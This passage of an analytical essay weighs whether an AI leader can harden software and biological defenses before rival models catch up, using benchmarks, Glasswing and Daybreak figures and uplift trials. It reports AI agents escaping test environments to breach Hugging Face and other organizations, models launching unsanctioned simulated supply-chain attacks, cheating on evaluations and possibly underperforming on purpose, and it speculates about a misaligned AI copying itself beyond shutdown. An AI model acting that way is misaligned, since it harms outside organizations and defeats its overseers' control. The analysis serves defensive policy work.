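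GPT-6 Astra did better in tests run by OpenAI's own experts than in Irregular's evaluation, which may be partly because it could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these tests, which targeted a widely used, hardened browser and a similarly hardened, widely used operating system. The experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system also took up to 12 hours. OpenAI then had Astra write patches and sent its findings to the software's maintainers, but the account of these tests gives no score for the patches.

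Repairs can also help attackers. In ExploitBench, another OpenAI test, the model receives a known flaw in a browser component and its fix, and tries to build a working attack. Astra got full marks on all 41 flaws. OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of them in training, and in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered. But Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Publishing a fix may therefore increase the danger to users who haven't installed it.

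Other tests examine what a model does without being asked. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or suppliers that the real target depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* put the rate at 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A model that attacks systems outside its assignment in more than a quarter of runs would be a risky choice for securing other people's networks, however skilled it was.

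### Finding and fixing flaws

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers had inserted flaws into real open-source programs, and together the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

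These totals combine seven systems, so no team did this well alone. They show that automated repair was already cheap in 2025, before any of the models in the attack tests above existed. The $152 can't be compared with the $168 for breaking into Zero Energy, because the first paid for work on a piece of software and the second for taking over a network.

AISI also describes a two-week defensive exercise in 2026, in which its staff used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several errors, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Because people and models worked together, this case study can't show how much the models contributed, but it resembles what a leader in AI would ask other organizations to do.

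### Is repair easier than exploitation?

A fair comparison gives the same model the same flaw, once to exploit and once to fix. *BountyBench*, a 2025 benchmark led by Stanford researchers, does this with 40 real flaws in 25 software systems. In the exploit task, the agent has to produce a working attack on a given flaw. In the patch task, it has to change the code so that a known attack fails and the program still works. In a third task, it has to find a flaw without being told where it is.

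Two other benchmarks allow a similar comparison. *SEC-bench* (2025) has separate tasks for triggering a known flaw and for patching it. *EVMbench*, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its exploit and patch tasks don't use exactly the same set of flaws.

| Benchmark | Agent | Exploited or triggered (%) | Patched (%) |
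|---|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench* | OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5 | 90 |
| *BountyBench* | OpenAI's Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5 | 90 |
| *BountyBench* | Anthropic's Claude Code | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| *BountyBench* | Best of the researchers' own agents on each task | 67.5 | 60 |
| *SEC-bench* | Best agent on each task | 18 | 34 |
| *EVMbench* | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 | about 40 |

In the 2025 tests, agents designed for programming were much better at repair than at attack. The researchers' own agents in *BountyBench* were more evenly balanced, so part of the difference probably comes from the software around the model. In *EVMbench*, the newest of these tests, agents were better at attack. OpenAI's explanation is that an agent draining money from a contract has a clear goal and can keep trying until it succeeds, while a good patch has to remove a subtle flaw without damaging anything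 else. So repair is often, but not reliably, easier than attack once somebody has located the flaw.

Finding flaws was much harder for the agents in *BountyBench* than fixing them. The best agent found only 12.5 percent of the flaws. If it patched 90 percent of those, a defender relying on it would have repaired about 11 percent of all the flaws. Attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. Newer models find far more flaws, which helps whichever side uses them first.

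The attacker also needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has five, all known to both sides, each side succeeds at the rates for Codex CLI with o3, and the outcomes are independent. With no patches, the attacker would succeed at least once about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.525⁵). If the defender tries to patch all five first, that chance falls to about 22 percent (1 − 0.9525⁵). Patching is fairly cheap and greatly reduces the risk, but the remaining risk would be too high for a program that could cause a catastrophe.

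#### What counts as a correct patch

Most graders check that the patched program builds, that the known attack fails, and that the program passes its existing tests. A bad patch can pass all three checks. For example, if a program crashes whenever a file is too long, a patch might reject only the file used in the test and leave the faulty length calculation in place. An attacker could then exploit the same flaw with a different file. A patch might also disable a feature that no test covers.

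*PVBench*, a 2026 benchmark, measured how often AI patches pass the usual checks but are still wrong. For 209 flaws in 20 projects, it added the tests that human developers had written alongside their own fixes. More than 40 percent of the AI patches that had passed the usual checks failed these extra tests. Some missed the cause of the flaw. Others broke the program's specification or departed from what its developers intended, though such errors aren't always security problems.

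If 40 percent of the patches in *BountyBench* had similar defects, the 90 percent success rate would fall to 54 percent, close to the agent's 47.5 percent for exploitation. That discount may be too large, because a patch that fails a stricter test can still stop the known attack. But exploits are easier to grade than patches, because a test can show that an attack gets control of the program, while a few tests can't establish that a patch is right. Repair scores are therefore more likely to be too high.

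### Removing whole classes of flaw

A leader could avoid part of this problem by making some kinds of flaw impossible. One method is *formal verification*, in which programmers precisely describe what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code always does it. If the description and the proof are sound, the result is close to the flawless software that Buterin hopes for.

Verified software has done well in tests. In a 2011 study, researchers ran randomly generated inputs through compilers, which translate source code into machine code, and found more than 300 bugs. They tested CompCert, a largely verified compiler, for about six years of processor time and found no translation errors in the verified parts, but did find bugs in the unverified parts. DARPA later rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4, a verified operating system kernel. It gave professional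 hackers control of one component, but they could not reach the flight controls from there.

The obstacle to proving software correct has been the amount of labor required. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving a program of 10 million lines, roughly the size of a browser, would take about 23,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that labor. In a 2025 benchmark of "vericoding", where a model writes code and proves that it meets a given description, ordinary language models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. Those tasks are much smaller than a browser, and the benchmark supplied the descriptions. For a real product, somebody has to decide what "correct" means, and a proof does not protect against dangers the description leaves out.

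Rewriting a program in a *memory-safe* language is less thorough but easier. Languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers often use such errors to take control. Google found in 2020 that about 70 percent of the serious security bugs in its Chrome browser were of this kind. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. In November 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. Most of that benefit came from writing new code in Rust, because rewriting old code used to be too slow.

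Porting software to Rust may no longer be slow. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, described porting it to Rust in 11 days. A leader six months ahead could do 16 ports of that length one after another, and many more in parallel. Sumner's account is evidence about speed, not an independent test of security. A port can introduce new logic errors, and mistakes such as forgetting to check a password are just as possible in Rust. Even so, this is the most promising result for a defending leader, because removing a class of flaws doesn't require finding each one before the attacker does.

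### Testing a stronger defender against a weaker attacker

The attack tests show what a model can do to systems that no comparable model has defended, and the repair tests mostly show whether a patch stops one known attack. Neither measures how much safer a network becomes after a better model has worked on it. Researchers could test this with the cyber ranges and models they already have.

The test would start with a network that the weaker model can usually break into, copied to make three sets. The stronger model would get a fixed budget and a fixed time to harden the first set, the weaker model would get the same for the second, and the third would be left unchanged. Both models would then attack all the copies without being told which set each copy came from. Simulated employees would use the network throughout, so that a defender couldn't win by shutting everything down.

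The most important result is how often the weaker model breaks into the networks that the stronger model hardened. Testing the stronger model against the same networks would show what happens if a follower catches up or steals the leader's model. Repeating the test with one day, one week and one month for hardening would give an estimate of defense time, at least for the technical work. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) presents a framework for testing AI agents that use commercial security products to harden a network. This framework could supply part of the defender's side of the test.

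Such a test would need many more runs than AISI's. If an attacker failed 12 times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as 22 percent. Researchers would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 1 percent. At $168 each, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, or more if failed attacks continued until their budget ran out. That is very little compared with the damage a wrong choice between hardening and preemption could do.

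Researchers would also have to make sure that the models tried their best and did not cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a misaligned model might deliberately attack badly and make the defenses look stronger than they are.

The experimenters could also install only some of the defender's fixes, since many real organizations install them late or not at all. If the stronger model protected the network with all its fixes installed but not with a fifth of them missing, a leader would do better to spend its time getting fixes installed than finding more flaws.

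## Cyberattack and defense in the field

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that, by its own account, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first gave it to organizations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI launched a similar program in May. These programs are the closest thing so far to a real trial of the case for tolerating followers, because in both a leader used its lead to harden other people's systems. Unlike the tests on simulated networks, they involved real owners, who had to check, write and install every fix, and real attackers, who were also getting better tools.

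### What early access achieved

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on April 7. The founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organizations whose failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this good, so the program reached only a small fraction of them.

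Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update doesn't give the total number of the 10,000 that the partners fixed.

Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard, and a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026) recorded what it showed in May.

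| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the backlog tripled. Many of the reports were recent, so the low share of fixes looks worse than it is. It is fairer to count only the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. Maintainers had more than five months to fix them, well over the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw. Even if all 629 fixes were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them. The true share could be higher if maintainers fixed some flaws without announcing it, or if some of the reports were wrong and needed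 no fix.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws nobody has patched yet, so it is a poor measure of the backlog. The delay is mostly the time people need to review and patch the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

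#### Doubts about the counts

Critics think the program achieved even less than these figures suggest. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of individual flaws (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. By November the ledger listed 217 fixes (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

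Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor flaws. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may benefit more from the reports. Outside firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real flaws, but Anthropic also sent thousands of unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them.

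The security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusts the underlying claim. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders need to check its figures, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests give some reason to think the model did have a lead in April, at least in carrying out attacks. But his criticism of the data is fair. Anthropic withholds details to keep them from attackers, which makes it hard to judge this kind of hardening while it is going on.

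#### OpenAI's program

OpenAI's Daybreak reached more organizations, but OpenAI published less about what they fixed. When Daybreak launched in May, Quartz (2026) reported that Cisco, Cloudflare, Oracle and several security companies were already using it, and that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's June 22 announcement, reported that the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI didn't break these figures down by severity or say how long the fixes took, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. The totals may include trivial errors that programmers would have corrected anyway.

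In August 2026, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* described how security companies could use OpenAI's models for their customers without giving those customers the models. This is a sensible way to reach organizations without their own experts. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* says is mainly for defenders short of resources.

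#### Who fixes flaws quickly

Across the two programs, the speed of repair seems to depend heavily on who owns the code. Companies using another Anthropic product on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

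A leader can supply some of the missing labor. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which paid experts check the findings and write fixes before contacting the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that they worked on 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes in the first week. Dozens of engineers cleared their schedules to do this, so the pace may be hard to sustain. But it suggests that a leader with plenty of money and a good tool for finding flaws should spend more of the money on people who can check and fix them.

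### When the head start runs out

AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders had. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a comparable model starting sometime between early August and early November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open models about four months behind in overall ability in May, which points to the earlier date. Anthropic was more optimistic, expecting in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

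By AISI's estimate, the head start had more or less ended by the time maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws. About half of the rest may not be serious, and a follower would not find them all, but it could well find many. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a security flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaws first.

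Among companies with closed models, the lead was shorter still. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, about as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's catching up did little harm because it also gave its models to defenders. The outcome would have been different if the second company had been careless or its model misaligned.

Some attackers steal access to closed models instead of waiting for open ones. Mandiant, Google's incident response division, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud account and used AI models at its expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. The thieves resell the access on underground markets. The model's safeguards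 may still block their requests, but the lag in raw capability can be close to zero for these attackers.

### How long fixes take to arrive

Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how many users have installed the 629 fixes. Browsers are about the best case for installing fixes, because their makers can update most copies over the internet. In October a researcher showed that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight certificates, which would let an attacker impersonate websites. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of the report and Mozilla in under three, according to Hackaday. Other software that trusts the same certificates may take far longer, because nobody can change all of it at once.

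Companies are slower to update their networks, and most UK businesses don't have a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Some fixes also take a lot of work. In November, Oracle and the developers of Java released a fix for a flaw in the program that runs Java code. Hackaday notes that owners have to replace this program everywhere it is installed, including inside packaged applications, and that the usual scanning tools won't find it. A company could install the update on its main servers and still have vulnerable copies elsewhere.

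AI is adding to this work. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle moved its main security updates from quarterly to monthly, and that NIST, the US standards agency, stopped analyzing every publicly reported flaw in depth because it couldn't keep up. Companies rely on such analysis to decide which updates to install first.

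The public evidence on industrial systems is mostly individual cases. Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026), a roundup of security news, lists a device that connects industrial equipment to networks. Researchers disclosed a flaw in it in April, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by June. In an interview with Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the chief executive of a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary discussed connected devices that stay in service for 20 years. If a manufacturer stops supporting such a device after ten years, its patch lag is effectively infinite for the next ten. A leader can't solve that by finding flaws, so it would have to replace or disconnect the device.

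### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to work out what the update fixed, and AI makes this faster. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) describes a case from a Google report on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. After attackers exploited two of its flaws in late August, researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day. Four days later, an attacker who probably also used AI launched such attacks against hundreds of organizations.

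Suppose an attack is ready five days after a fix comes out, and a company takes 14 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for nine days. If its suppliers publish one serious fix a month, it is exposed about 30 percent of the time. If they publish one a week, the periods overlap and it is always exposed to at least one flaw. So a burst of fixes can make slow companies less safe for a while, even though each fix makes the software better. Publishing fewer fixes is also dangerous, because anyone with a good model may find the same flaws without help.

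Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the supplier has had any time to fix it. Such flaws are called *zero-days*. Google found that a group with suspected links to China had been exploiting one in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before there was a patch. Installing updates quickly doesn't help against a zero-day, but a leader's flaw finder could if the supplier ran it before the attackers found the flaw.

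Secrecy doesn't reliably give the defender more time either. The company that found the Java flaw published it early because the details had leaked, and it had done the same the month before with a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on. A leader with a list of thousands of unfixed flaws therefore has to protect that list, because a follower that stole it would get the results of the leader's work without needing a comparable model.

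### Why attackers can use AI more freely

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can." Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his reasons:

- An attacker can tell when an attack has worked, which makes it easy for an AI to try again until it succeeds. A defender often has no such signal. If nothing happens after a change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.
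- A failed attack usually costs the attacker little, but defenders work on systems that people are using. A bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.
- Because of that danger, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon's second reason applies even without AI. Microsoft's April 2026 security update could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly, and the company had to issue emergency repairs. An AI that installed every update within minutes would have spread that fault faster. As a compromise, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offers some customers patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished reviewing them. These customers get the patches sooner but have to do their own testing.

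The argument seems strongest for networks in daily use and weaker for software not yet in use. Mozilla could let an AI search a browser for flaws before release, run its usual tests, and throw away any fix that failed them. A mistake at that stage only wastes some engineering time. This suggests that a leader should harden software as much as possible before release, though that doesn't protect old equipment already in place.

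Chismon's claim is also about the present. His agency is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the agency hopes some of this will eventually work without human intervention. Chismon thinks such defense isn't ready to rely on, and advises organizations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports for human analysts. He would judge each automated action partly by how much it could affect and whether anyone could undo it. John Hultquist of Google is more impatient, and told reporters that "we will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Google was launching a product of that kind at the time, so his view warrants some caution.

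### Have attacks increased?

Martin wrote on September 22, 2026, that suppliers had been releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. If AI favored attackers as much as Chismon fears, attacks should have risen sharply by then.

Few of the newly found flaws seem to have been used in attacks. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the main public catalog in 2026 up to mid-November, only about 200 (about one in 475) were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Defenders who can't install every patch can start with the ones for those flaws. But a flaw is listed only after somebody has exploited it and somebody else has noticed, so the list doesn't help the first victims, and the true number of exploited flaws is higher.

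Google's figures from November are less reassuring. The number of flaws disclosed and exploited nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google counted 22 zero-days in August, up from a monthly average of 8 in 2025, but August may have been unusual, since the 2026 average was 11. The increase from 8 to 11 is real but small next to the growth in Microsoft's monthly fixes, from 100 the year before to nearly 1,100 in November.

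A defensive head start that worked to some extent could explain these figures. So could attackers having so many old flaws to use that they had little need for new ones, or successful attacks that nobody has discovered. The VMware attacks went on for more than two months before they became public, so counts made in September could easily miss attacks from August. I would be surprised if attacks had risen as fast as patching and nobody had noticed, but the record is too short to show that defenders are winning.

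### Criminal and state campaigns

In 2025 attackers used AI mostly as an assistant. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025) describes groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that used Google's model to research targets, write deceptive emails and develop malicious software. One Iranian group revealed part of its infrastructure by pasting code into the model and asking for help. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for such mistakes, but nobody can when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

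AI took over more of the work of cyberattacks during 2026. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an attack on a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it widely, though Google believes it may have stopped them first. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that in the second quarter, an apparently criminal group used an AI coding assistant to build and run a large campaign to steal login details in less than six hours.

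By autumn several groups were using freely available programs in which AI agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using one such program, ARTEX, since at least August against finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. According to the alert, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Google saw attackers use a similar program against American aerospace companies.

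Google also found a server running a kind of system it had not seen before, which turned newly published patches into attacks and launched them with no human involved. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or show that the automated attacks had produced the stolen data. The system also exploited flaws that already had a fix. The discovery is good evidence that criminals can automate this kind of attack, but weaker evidence of how much damage the automation has done.

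Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, which gives defenders some hope. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. But Google expects the tools to become stealthier, and detection only helps organizations that have someone monitoring their systems.

### The organizations that defenses reach last

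*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, is about what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone argue that many of these organizations have been safe only because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5 percent chance of earning $20,000, making it worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled work, a criminal has no reason to try it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defenses haven't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to break into AISI's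 simulated network, so such a low cost seems possible, at least on networks that nobody is monitoring.

They also expect attackers to be harder to identify. Investigators have often recognized a group by human habits, such as the way it writes its tools, and attacks that use AI may show fewer of these habits. If so, the threat of arrest would deter fewer criminals.

The paper's most important point for a leader is that these companies tend to invest in security after an attack rather than before. A leader that offers them a free tool for finding flaws may get little response. It would probably do better to work through suppliers whose products protect many customers at once, as both Glasswing and Daybreak try to do. In November, for example, an attacker used a flaw in Optimizely, a web-testing service, to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and CNN. Securing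 Optimizely would have protected all of them. But a supplier can't turn on two-factor authentication for a customer that refuses it, or replace a factory's old equipment.

### When laboratories' own agents attacked

In 2026 AI systems also broke into real organizations without being told to. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems during security tests. These cases are the closest thing to a field record of attacks by misaligned AI, but the models were working on tests their developers had set, and nothing suggests that they were trying to take control of anything beyond those tests.

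The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13. OpenAI said its agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test scored them.

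Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In November, California sued the company, accusing it of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI rejects the accusation and says it has since strengthened its security.

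Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests the company had misconfigured, in incidents going back to April. In one incident, according to the Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Developers therefore can't assume they will notice immediately when their own model attacks somebody, even when they are testing it for that ability.

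Martin reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Changing exposed passwords, requiring a second form of identification and limiting what each account can reach might have stopped them, but finding and fixing thousands of software flaws would not have. These measures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a leader that wants quick results should probably promote them alongside its flaw finder.

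Unsanctioned AI attackers may be capable of harder attacks than the ones they have used so far. An attacker has no reason to try a harder route when an easy one is open, and the newest models have beaten much better protection in AISI's tests. Closing the easy routes would make an attack more difficult and give defenders more time to notice it, but it would not by itself stop a persistent and capable model.

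The Hugging Face attack was also easier to end than an attack by a misaligned follower might be, because the agents ran on systems OpenAI could control and OpenAI was willing to stop them once it knew. Identifying them still took a week after the attack was over. If an AI used such a week to copy itself onto other people's computers, its owner could no longer switch it off.

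## Biology: trials, laboratory studies and the record of countermeasures

OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew they had attacked Hugging Face, but nobody can switch off a virus already spreading between people. A leader that does not preempt its followers therefore needs biological defenses that are in place before an attack, or that work fast enough to stop an outbreak while it is small.

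Researchers can't stage realistic biological attacks the way they stage cyberattacks, and real ones have been very rare, so most of the evidence on attack comes from studies of how much AI helps people with biological tasks. There is more evidence on defense, mainly because of COVID-19.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Most tests of AI in biology only require a model to answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether those answers help people do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had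 access to the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

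The first row was the main result, and AI made no visible difference to it. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more completions. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for the AI models and users tested. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task an attacker has to complete would overstate the effect, since the same analysis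 put the improvement for the three core tasks together at only about 1.3 times.

AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. On the DNA assembly task, however, the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners had trouble getting accurate ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

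The trial ended in August 2025, and much better models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Specialized biology models already make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people are getting better at using AI. But the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

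For an AI leader, an even bigger limitation is that the trial tested amateurs. A state has trained virologists, and a misaligned AI might hire or deceive one. The trial didn't measure how much AI would help such a person.

### What the models know

Models look much more capable on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists, even in their own specialties.

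That ability now extends to models a company cannot monitor. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the open-weight model Beam a score of 52 percent on the virology test, on which experts averaged 22.1 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent and experts 31 percent. Reflection AI measured Beam's scores itself. It also reports that Beam declines or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests of all kinds. But people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so refusals protect mainly against those who lack the skill or patience to do that.

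Developers also judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because AI notably improved novices' plans for acquiring a bioweapon in the company's own trials. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A leader deciding how much time it has would want larger trials run by an organization that doesn't sell the model.

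In their own study, 57 novices worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The expert comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were probably not making full use of them.

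The two studies used models of about the same age, but AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer than to work in a laboratory. The studies used different measures, but manual skill and the ability to recognize a bad result probably explain much of the gap. Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes it, AI can give detailed help with weapons development, but practical barriers make the real increase in risk very uncertain.

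Those barriers would shrink if an AI could order materials and run an automated laboratory by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends restricting such purchases and requiring a person to approve high-risk experiments. These controls are especially useful against a misaligned AI, which needs people or machines to do the physical work.

### A defense that AI evaded, and its repair

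Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Most large suppliers use software to screen each order against known dangerous sequences. In fall 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft set out to test whether AI could defeat this software. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while the protein's shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

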